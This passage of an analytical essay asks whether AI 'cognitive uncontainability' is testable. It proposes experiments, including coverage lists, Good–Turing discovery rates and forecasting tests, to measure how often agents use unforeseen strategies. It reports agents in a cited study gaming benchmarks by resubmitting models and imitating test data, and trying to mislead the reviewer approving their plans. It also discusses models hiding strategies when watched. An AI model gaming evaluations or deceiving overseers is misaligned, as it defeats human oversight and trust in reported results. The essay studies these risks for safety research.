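The two sides also have to decide in advance how broad a class can be, because otherwise each can choose the breadth that favors its position after seeing the results. The list from 2020 covered anywhere from 13% to 100% of the same eight exploits, depending on how broad the classes were allowed to be.

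When a specific prediction fails, its defender can still fall back on the bare claim and say that the agent was too weak or the domain too simple. That may be reasonable once, but after the defender has done it several times, the only version of the claim left is one that no observation could refute. Arbital's 1/3 figure has a related problem, since nobody can test it on agents weaker than a superintelligence.

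### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "only ever explains data after the fact". The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. They object mainly to the book's thesis that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, which will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. They ask for testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and don't require the superintelligence itself as evidence.

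Critics had made much the same complaint in earlier forum exchanges. They argued that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky as it approaches. Someone whose model of intelligence makes disaster nearly certain should also be able to derive an unusual prediction that people can check before the disaster.

Defenders replied that an end point is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it, as when a chess program beats a novice. Nor can anybody say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, they added, but the chance that it survives for an hour is about 1 in 10¹⁸. This is true, but the example also supports the critics. The theory behind the one-hour forecast also implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which a physicist can easily check. Similarly, someone who can't name the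 unlisted strategy an agent will use should still be able to say roughly how often such strategies will turn up across many agents and tasks.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI motives will be alien. This has no bearing on uncontainability, which does not depend on what an agent wants. A surgeon with excellent motives, for example, may be uncontainable to a patient.

Barnett and colleagues also deny that people will get only one try at making AI safe. They expect engineers to find and fix problems in successive versions, as happened with cars and planes. If they are right, an incomplete list will usually do less harm, because people can add to it after each surprise. But each surprise would still show that the list had been incomplete.

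Defenders of uncontainability can more easily meet the demand for predictions about earlier systems than answer the complaint that they explain data afterwards. Yudkowsky's definition covers game programs and simple search algorithms as well as superintelligences, but the evolved radio, move 37 and most of the exploits were cited as evidence after they had happened.

Barnett and colleagues' cookie example also applies here. They call it implausible, without specific evidence, that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone, even though many possible motives would fit the cookies. Similarly, the coworker, like almost every adult, could surely think of some way to harm the office that isn't on anyone's list, but that is no reason to worry about them. Uncontainability distinguishes an AI agent from a coworker only if it predicts that unlisted strategies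 become more common as the capability gap grows or the domain gets richer.

Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks from AI have direct precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Applied to strategies, this suggests that most harmful ones will be new instances of known classes. Someone who expects many new classes is making a different forecast, and people can observe which kind of strategy appears, possibly quite soon.

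### How good the replies are

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares have compared the dispute to two people watching a fire in a room with a dog inside. Both expect the fire to spread, but one thinks it will kill the dog and the other thinks it will somehow spare it. Their predictions are the same until the end, so neither can call the other's view untestable without admitting the same about their own.

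That is right about those two people, but it gives neither of them a reason for confidence. If every observation is equally likely on both views, nothing they see should change their initial odds. The views are also not symmetric when one allows more outcomes than the other. A forecaster who says the sky may or may not be blue tomorrow can't be wrong, unlike one who says it will be blue. "Your list may be missing something" is like the vaguer forecast. Anyone who says the list is complete takes the greater risk, and deserves more credit if a good search finds no exception.

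A second reply is that a claim can be hard to test and still be true. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Statements about it were untestable then, but some of them were true, and within about 25 years chemists were identifying elements in the Sun from its light. If nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either, so untestability can't count against both. But Popper's Latin formula is just as hard to test, and it almost certainly doesn't exist. People should be suspicious of great confidence in a claim that nobody can check.

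A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that logical and structural arguments are also valid evidence, and that some behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The earlier calculation about combining regularities is such an argument, but its inputs were invented. People have to study a real domain to find out how many unknown regularities it contains and how many combinations of them work.

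Defenders also point out that they expected AI systems to act as agents when many people expected passive tools or thought that general AI was out of reach in their lifetimes. Events have favoured the defenders, but that disagreement was mostly about what kind of AI people would build, not whether its strategies could be listed in advance. A model that only answers questions can still produce a proof nobody had thought of, and an agent with many tools can do everything in familiar ways.

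The evidence also counts against the view that programs can only do what their programmers had in mind, but such evidence had existed for nearly 20 years when Yudkowsky defined uncontainability in 2015. Another reader who answered Barnett and colleagues warned against mistaking knowledge of a field's familiar problems for foresight. This reader cited the 1998 bicycle that rode in circles and a Lego robot from 2004. The robot's designers rewarded it for staying on a track and expected it to drive round the circuit. It had no option to stand still, but it learned to creep backwards by alternating left and right turns, so it went back and forth along the same straight section.

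Some forecasts from Yudkowsky's institute were about what an AI could do, such as making money over the internet or being charismatic. These have held up well. They were also existential claims, meaning claims that some AI could do these things, so even many chatbots without charisma would not have refuted them.

### How far one surprise should move someone

Suppose someone is undecided between the claim and a rival view of current AI agents. The claim is that agents fairly often succeed with strategies that fit no class on a careful list. The rival view is that this is very rare, and that most surprises come from careless specifications and known kinds of exploit.

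Surprising exploits are common on the rival view too, since even a simple search can produce them, as Yudkowsky accepts. Let the chance that a surprising exploit makes the news this year be 95% if the claim is right and 80% if the rival is right. These figures are only illustrations. By Bayes's theorem, someone who starts at 50% and then reads about such an exploit should believe the claim with probability

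(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

An exploit that fits no class on a list published beforehand would be rarer on both views but much more informative. The second row of the table puts its probability at 30% if the claim is right and 3% if the rival is right.

| Observation within a year | Chance if the claim is right | Chance if the rival is right | Belief in the claim after seeing it | Belief after not seeing it |
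|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surprising exploit makes the news | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| An exploit fits no class on a dated list | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

A sceptic who starts at 10% would move to 12% after the news story and to 53% after the exploit that fits no class.

Ten news stories would raise the undecided person's confidence from 50% to 85% if each were independent evidence, but they usually aren't. Ten cases from a collection of anecdotes should hardly change anyone's mind, because a collector could find that many whichever view was right.

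The last column of the table matters as much as the one before it. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) sets out the rule that connects them:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Here H is the hypothesis and E is the observation. In the first row, an undecided person gives the news story an 87.5% chance, halfway between 80% and 95%. They therefore see an 87.5% chance of ending up at 54% and a 12.5% chance of ending up at 20%, which averages to the 50% they started with. Someone who expects to see a surprising exploit, and would gain a little confidence from it, must lose a lot of confidence if none appears.

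### Predicting a surprise and explaining one

Yudkowsky can't have tailored the definition to fit move 37, because he first published it in July 2015 and last revised it that December, about three months before the match in Seoul. But the definition implied no testable prediction about the match. If AlphaGo had won all five games with textbook moves, few people would have cited those games as evidence against uncontainability.

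Before the match, someone could have predicted that most of these ten professionals would call at least one of AlphaGo's moves a mistake, and that six months later most of them would call the same move good. This prediction could easily have been false, because the professionals might have liked every move or continued to dislike the ones they had called mistakes.

Choosing the evidence after a match makes it much easier to find support for the claim. Suppose a match has 20 independent features that a commentator might pick out, and each has a 5% chance of looking remarkable even if the claim is false. A commentator who names one feature in advance has a 5% chance of being right by luck, while one who waits to see which features stand out has a 64% chance of finding at least one.

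Facts that people already knew can still be strong evidence for a theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, about 43 arcseconds per century. This was strong evidence because he couldn't have adjusted the theory to give another figure. By contrast, uncontainability is compatible with AlphaGo's move 37, but it would also have been compatible with almost any other move.

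Yudkowsky did take a risk of this kind during the match. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discussed how AlphaGo seemed to play games that looked even to human players but that it won in the end. He wrote the piece after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. AlphaGo then lost the fourth, and he added a note that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated the piece. The charge that he always reinterprets failures as successes doesn't fit this case, though this is only one fairly small case.

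### When the absence of surprise counts as proof

Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that their accusers took an evil life as proof of guilt. They took a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses the story to show why it is wrong to count opposite observations as support for the same belief.

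Someone could defend uncontainability whatever the evidence, by saying that unlisted strategies prove it and that when none appear, the agent must be hiding them. *What is Evidence?* compares a belief that nothing could change to a retina that ends up in the same state whatever light enters it, which would leave its owner blind.

Concealment is still a real possibility. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. replies to Barnett and colleagues that the best current models probably know when people are testing them, and that a model may not try to escape or take over unless it knows it can. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

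But if a defender argues that agents conceal their strategies, then finding one also supports the claim less. In the earlier example, an exploit that fits no class on a dated list had a 30% chance of appearing if the claim was right. If agents hide half of such exploits, the chance drops to 15%. A year without one then lowers an undecided person's belief to 47% instead of 42%, and a year with one raises it to 83% instead of 91%. If agents hide nine in ten, the chance is 3%, the same as on the rival view, and neither result changes the person's belief.

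The same evidence can make concealment more probable and uncontainability as a whole less probable. Suppose someone gives the rival view 50%, and splits the other 50% equally between agents that use unlisted strategies openly and agents that hide nine in ten of them. After a year without an unlisted exploit, the probability of agents that hide them rises from 25% to 27%, but the probability of agents that use them openly falls from 25% to 19%, so the total for uncontainability drops from 50% to 46%.

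Anyone who thinks that agents are hiding strategies should therefore look for direct evidence, such as an agent behaving differently when it has reason to believe that nobody is watching. Without such evidence, a year in which no unexpected strategy appears should count at least slightly against uncontainability.

### What follows if the claim is true

If an agent is cognitively uncontainable, people should put less trust in lists of what it might do. Suppose an evaluator thinks an agent would have a 50% chance of stealing a file if nobody took precautions. She lists the ways she can think of for it to do so and blocks them all. In the past, lists like hers have covered 80% of successful thefts. She should then put the remaining risk at about 10%, or higher if the agent would look for other routes when it found the listed ones blocked.

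The claim gives her a reason to leave some risk for strategies that aren't on her list, but she can't work out how much from the claim alone. The 10% depends on the record of earlier lists and on her estimate of how likely the agent was to steal the file in the first place. With a record of 99% coverage, the remaining risk would be 0.5%.

The claim also doesn't justify confidence in any particular outcome. The possibility that an agent might find a way nobody has thought of is a reason to doubt a safety proof that rests on a list, but not a reason to expect that the agent will find one or want to use it. People defending against the agent may also find methods that aren't on anyone's list. Arguing that an incomplete list leads to catastrophe requires further premises about the agent's motives and about people's ability to notice and correct mistakes, and Barnett and colleagues dispute those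 premises.

Caution doesn't require certainty, though. S.K. argues that if a superintelligence had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, people still shouldn't build it until they had made the risk of genocide negligible. Many people who think disaster unlikely could accept that. But the 20% would need separate evidence, because an evaluator can't derive it just from knowing that her list is incomplete.

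## Tests that would count for or against the claim

The 80% in that example would have to come from a record of earlier lists and what they missed. Hardly any of the cases so far have such a record, because people rarely wrote down the strategies they expected before the agent acted. Researchers could build one. The table lists four experiments, any of which could count against the claim.

| Test | Procedure | Measure | Result that would count against the claim |
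|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Experts register a list of strategies, the agent runs, and blind judges sort its successes | Share of successes that fit a listed class | Coverage stays high as the domain gets richer and the capability gap grows |
| Discovery rate | Judges sort successes into classes as they accumulate | Chance that the next success belongs to a new class | That chance falls towards zero as fast for a strong agent in a rich domain as for a weak one in a simple domain |
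| Forecasts | Forecasters give probabilities for the agent's next action and its final result | Improvement over guessing, for each question | Forecasts of a stronger agent's actions are as good as forecasts of an equal's |
| Recognition | Experts see strategies without their outcomes and say which will work | Share of working strategies they accept, and of failing ones they reject | Experts recognise a stronger agent's working strategies as well as their peers' |

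### Coverage

Suppose ten programmers have a week to list the ways an agent could pass a set of software tests without writing the program it was asked for. They publish the list before the agent sees the task. For each kind of strategy, they also write a precaution that would stop it, which keeps them from listing something as vague as "satisfies the tests in an unintended way" and claiming to have foreseen everything.

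The agent then makes several hundred attempts. Two judges independently sort the successes into the listed classes or "none of these". They don't know whether a strong agent, a weak agent or a person produced each success, so they can't favour the answer they expect.

Researchers would repeat this test with weaker and stronger agents, and with simpler and richer versions of the task. If the list covered 95 of the weak agent's first 100 successes and 80 of the strong agent's, a difference that large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. If it covered 95 and 94, the capability gap would have made almost no difference, and a defender of the claim would have to say how large a gap is needed to make one.

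A coverage figure also needs a comparison, because experts fail to anticipate one another. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. They then checked how much of the human research published in 2026 the proposals had anticipated. A language model compared the ideas part by part (the problem, the approach, the research plan and so on), with more weight on parts that papers rarely share. The agents' proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. The human papers themselves covered only 11% to 14% of each other's ideas.

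A coverage test should also measure what share of other experts' successful strategies the experts' list covers. If the list covers 60% of those and 55% of the agent's, most of its failure to cover the agent's strategies has little to do with AI.

Zhong and colleagues also had experts review some of the work without knowing who wrote it. Among the AI proposals, the ones with ideas found in no human paper did worst. An idea that nobody listed is often a poor one, so a coverage test should count only strategies that worked.

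### Twenty-eight researchers against automated ones

One recent experiment comes fairly close to a coverage test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid 28 people with AI safety experience to propose ways to train small language models out of bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas in total for seven kinds of failure. Teams of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same problems, trying one training method after another.

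On all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements.

For uncontainability, whether the winning methods lay outside what the people had proposed matters more than who won. On deception, the winning methods did not lie outside those proposals. Chen and colleagues print the best human idea and the best AI method in full. At their core, both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly, using the model's own answers as training examples. Both also cite the same earlier paper on this kind of training.

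The human's refinement was to concentrate training on prompts where the model had given in to pressure. The AI's refinement was to use pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to respond to the truth of the statement instead of contradicting everything. The AI's method is a new instance of a class that a person had already proposed.

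That is one pair out of seven, so we can't calculate a coverage figure from it. Novelty ratings give a little more evidence. AI judges searched the literature and rated each method's novelty from 1 to 100. The agents' winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The agents also mostly used familiar approaches. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper.

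Chen and colleagues then ran two more searches in which the agents could train a model only with methods that an AI judge found surprising. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and the methods matched or beat the earlier winners on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a separate behavioural audit, the unusual method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents' ordinary search had therefore missed some effective methods, which an expert might not have listed either.

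Nobody can tell whether the researchers could have listed the agents' strategies in advance, because they never wrote such a list. Each of them worked up one to three ideas in detail rather than trying to name every approach that might work. Asking the same 28 people to spend an hour listing approaches before the agents started would have tested whether they could, with very little extra effort.

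The same study happens to include a small coverage test. An AI monitor checked the agents' records for cheating, using a prompt that listed ten kinds and "other". It caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark. The prompt listed both kinds. In eight attempts, some of which also belong to those two groups, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer who approved its plans, which was not one of the ten listed kinds. At least three of the 39 attempts involved neither resubmitting a model nor imitating the benchmark.

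This puts coverage by those two headings at 92% at most. The true figure could be much lower, since a monitor given a list of ten kinds of cheating is likely to be best at detecting those kinds.

### Discovery rate and the Good–Turing estimate

Researchers can also measure how often new classes turn up without asking anyone for a list. Suppose an agent has succeeded at a task 200 times and judges have sorted the successes into classes. Most successes belong to a few common classes, but 12 classes have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next success will belong to a class nobody has seen is roughly

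classes seen once / number of successes = 12 / 200 = 6%

According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published the Good–Turing estimate in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre.

It works because each of the 200 successes can be treated as if it came after the other 199. Twelve are the only success in their class, so someone who had seen only the other 199 would have found each of those 12 new. If the next success comes from the same source as the first 200, it should be new about as often, which is 12 times in 200.

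More formally, let class *i* have probability pᵢ, and let *n* be the number of successes. On average, the estimate equals

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

and the true chance of a new class equals

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The two averages differ by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point after 200 successes. A single sample can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that the error will be no more than

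1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/n)

with 95% confidence. For 200 successes, that is 36 percentage points, which is nearly useless. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of classes, and the error is usually far smaller. Treating the 12 as a random count gives a rough range of 3% to 10%. But anyone who wanted a guarantee of being within five points would need about 10,000 successes.

If the claim is true, the discovery rate should fall more slowly for stronger agents and in richer domains. If a strong agent in a rich domain and a weak agent in a simple one both had a 1% discovery rate after 1,000 successes, that would count against the claim.

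A low discovery rate doesn't show that anyone could have listed the classes in advance, since the judges compile them afterwards. An agent could use strategies nobody expected in its first 50 successes and no new ones in the next 1,000. Its evaluators would have failed to list its strategies beforehand, but after the first 50 successes they could rely quite heavily on the list compiled from them.

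### Species of bugs

Software testers already use this estimate. They often test a program with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. If a fuzzer runs for a week and finds no security flaw, the program may still have one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like an ecological survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the behaviour it triggers, such as its path through the code, corresponds to the insect's species.

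An input that exposed a flaw would be a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one can't be higher than the chance that it belongs to any new species. Testers can estimate the chance of a new species even if they have never seen a flaw. Böhme tried the method on six open-source programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs.

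An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to an agent that has never done anything harmful. If 12 kinds of behaviour each appeared only once in 200 runs, the chance of a harmful kind on the next run would be at most about 6%, provided the judges would recognise it as harmful and new.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a related method that puts an upper limit on the chance that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit is meant to hold with 95% confidence even if testers check it after every session and stop whenever they like. That would suit a discovery-rate test, because a researcher might stop as soon as the figure looked good.

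### When the estimate fails

The calculation assumes that the next success comes from the same source as the others, which is no longer true when a developer releases a new version of the agent. The 12 rare classes from the old version provide no information about strategies that only the new version can carry out. This limitation is serious because people worry most about agents stronger than any they have tested.

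An agent can also change during the test. Many fuzzers use what they have learned from earlier inputs to choose later ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that this makes the chance of finding a particular error rise over time, and offers new estimators that account for the increase.

Chen and colleagues' agents would cause the same difficulty, because they posted their results on a shared forum and built on each other's methods. Copying fills the record with repeats and leaves few classes seen only once, so the estimated discovery rate falls. Then one agent finds a better method and the others adopt it. On two of the ten failures, the agents switched their main training method about halfway through the run.

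An agent that deliberately held back a strategy during testing would invalidate the estimate. Even an honest agent may have rare strategies that don't appear in testing. A strategy it uses once in 1,000 successes has an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 200, and that strategy could be the most harmful one.

The estimate also depends on how the judges draw the classes, even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. If they decided that the 12 classes seen once were six classes seen twice each, the estimate would drop from 6% to 0%. If they split the common classes more finely and ended up with 60 seen once, it would rise to 30%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes this effect in its own data, where grouping items by wording counts paraphrases as different items and so exaggerates how much is new.

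Judges can limit the influence of their choice of classes by fixing their sorting rule before the runs and reporting the discovery rate for both a broad and a narrow set of classes. If a strong agent has a higher rate than a weak one on both, the choice of classes probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Forecasts of actions and results

The copying argument implies that a weaker player can't foresee all of a stronger player's moves, though they may confidently expect to lose. A forecasting test would compare how accurately weaker players predict the moves with how accurately they predict the result, and measure how the difference changes as the skill gap grows.

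Calibration alone won't do. The forecaster who couldn't tell Deep Blue's next move from RandomBlue's was perfectly calibrated. The test also has to reward forecasters for committing themselves. One common way is to measure their surprise at what happened, in bits:

surprise = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

A forecaster who gives each of 30 legal moves the same probability has a surprise of 4.9 bits whichever move is played. One who averages 3 bits has removed 39% of that surprise. For the result (win, draw or loss), equal probabilities give 1.58 bits, and a forecaster who averages 0.2 bits has removed 87%. These percentages make predictions of the move and the result roughly comparable.

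If the claim is right, the same forecasters should get worse at predicting actions and better at predicting results as agents get stronger. If club players could forecast a grandmaster's moves as well as they forecast each other's, the capability gap would not explain why moves are hard to foresee. If forecasts of the result also got worse, people would have less reason to trust the reassuring half of the argument, that they can at least tell who will win.

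A useful third question for forecasters is how likely the agent's successful strategy is to fit none of the classes on their list. If they say 10% and this happens about 10% of the time, their list is incomplete, but they know roughly how often it fails. They would then have a tested probability for the "something else" that Salmon thought nobody could evaluate.

Experts could make such forecasts for each new generation of AI models. They would see everything known about a model's exploits up to some date, write down what they expected from its successor, and check their predictions a few months later. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI forecaster this way, by having it predict the novel or rare failures of one generation from what people knew about the previous one.

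### Matching an engine's moves

The share of a chess player's moves that match a top engine's first choice already gives a rough measure of how well people foresee a stronger agent's actions, because a player who knew which move the engine would choose would usually play it. But the results for the engine Leela in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* show a problem with this measure.

By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1900 scores about 99 points in 100 games against one rated 1100. Yet players at both ratings matched the moves of one strong version of Leela 40% of the time. Either match rates barely depend on skill, or the stronger players' better moves came in positions where the engine preferred a third move. Either way, the raw match rate is a poor measure of the capability gap.

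A likely reason is that many chess moves are easy, such as recapturing a queen. A few difficult positions decide the games, and an average over all moves hides them. A better test would score only the positions where a wrong move changes the result. It would also have people predict the engine's move directly, because a player in a real game may prefer a move that is harder for a human opponent to answer.

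Go professionals matched KataGo's choice about as often as club players matched their engine's. The professionals are far stronger, but Go offers many more moves to choose from, so the two figures don't show which group is closer to its engine.

An agent's results may be easier to forecast when the forecaster can read its plan. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models proposed 415 small experiments and predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set. Their predictions were better than a simple base rate, but weren't measurably more accurate than those of fresh copies of the same models, which had only the original research paper and the registered plans. The evaluator was exactly as capable as the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well a weaker evaluator could forecast from the same plans.

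### Recognition

Testing the strong form of the claim, as *Strong uncontainability* defines it, requires a different experiment. Experts would read descriptions of strategies, with the outcomes removed, and predict which would succeed. Half of the strategies would be ones that worked, and the rest would be similar ones that failed. Some would come from the agent and others from the experts' peers.

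The strategies from peers are essential, because experts can be bad at predicting what will work even when no AI is involved. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 researchers pairs of ideas from their own field and asked which had worked better in published experiments. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right about 22, no better than chance. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after scoring, raised this to 27. A language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 right.

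People had written all of these ideas, and most of the judges had published on the topics they were judging. The task didn't require them to discover new laws of physics or keep up with a smarter mind. So if experts did no better than chance when judging an AI's strategies, that result alone would not establish strong uncontainability. The 45 pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each, so they might do better in other conditions.

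Suppose experts accept 70% of their peers' working strategies but only 40% of the agent's, and then accept 75% of the agent's after reading a page of background facts. That pattern would support the strong form of the claim, because the experts lacked facts and could use them once they had them. If they had accepted 68% of the agent's strategies at the start, the result would count against the strong form. If they still accepted only 40% after reading the page, either the page explained the facts poorly or the experts couldn't follow it, and the researchers would have to try other explanations to find out which.

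The failing strategies need explanations as good as those for the working ones. Otherwise the experts might learn to accept any strategy that comes with an explanation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research by AI agents could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The test has to count wrong acceptances as well as wrong rejections, because an expert who accepts everything will recognise every working strategy.

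A test of the claim also needs real outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, point out that one recent test of research judgement scores answers by what experts prefer, because nobody has run the proposed research. That scoring can't show whether experts miss good strategies, because it defines a good strategy as one they prefer. Kanke avoided the problem by having a separate AI system attempt every proposed experiment, including those ranked last.

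The grandmasters who rejected AlphaZero's moves made the kind of error a recognition test would count. But the study they took part in had no comparable puzzles based on other grandmasters' ideas, so it can't show whether AlphaZero's moves were unusually hard to recognise.

### Stand-ins for a future gap

Researchers can't run these experiments on an agent that doesn't exist yet, but they can use smaller gaps in ability as stand-ins. Novices could list the ways a chess master might win from a given position, and other masters could judge whether the list covered what happened. Chess engines let researchers choose the size of the gap. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares human players with versions of Stockfish restricted to different strengths, and the same settings could provide opponents ranging from slightly to vastly stronger than the people making the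 lists.

Language models can play both evaluator and agent. A small model lists the strategies it expects, a larger one does the task, and researchers can repeat this thousands of times. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, deals with a similar arrangement, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who will one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the best method that AI agents found closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could have achieved with correct answers. This result is about supervision and doesn't show that the weak model could have listed the strong model's strategies in advance.

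Tests outside games with ratings also need a way to measure the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn compare AI models with human experts by how much computing each needs to reach the same score on a research problem. The best model they tested, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less than the best expert, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. Direct comparison stops working far from the human level, so they link distant models through intermediate ones and multiply the ratios. In a long chain, error would accumulate with each comparison.

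Extending the results to a larger gap requires assuming, among other things, that the trend keeps its shape. Suppose a list misses 5% of successes when the agent is 200 rating points stronger than the people who wrote it, and 10% when it is 400 points stronger. These two measurements fit a missing share that grows by five percentage points with every 200 rating points, but they fit one that doubles with every 200 equally well. At a gap of 800, the list would miss 20% of successes in the first case and 40% in the second.

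Another assumption is that the larger gap will be of the same kind. A chess master knows more than a novice, but that knowledge is in books, and other masters can judge the results. If an agent's strategies are beyond all human experts, the judges may be unable to classify a success. They would have to count it as unlisted or leave it out, and the coverage figure could depend heavily on that choice.

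Weak and strong language models usually learn from much of the same text, so a small model's list may cover more of a large model's strategies than a human's list would. Researchers who relied on such pairs would probably be too optimistic about how well people could list a superhuman agent's strategies.

Neither stand-in captures the medieval householder's problem very well, because the householder lacked facts that nobody alive had. *Strong uncontainability* uses the tenth century as a stand-in for the present, and asks why we should think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Researchers might be able to recreate the householder's problem with a language model trained only on text from before 1850. They could ask it to list ways of cooling a house and then show it the design of an air conditioner. By giving it the missing physics one fact at a time, they could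 test whether it had failed through ignorance or lack of ability. Keeping later knowledge out of the training text would be hard, because old books come with modern introductions and catalogue notes.

Researchers can check an extrapolation before they rely on it. They could fit a curve to the coverage measured at gaps of up to 400 points, write down the coverage it predicts at 800, and then measure the coverage there. If the prediction fails, they should not use the curve for agents with a lead of more than 800 points.
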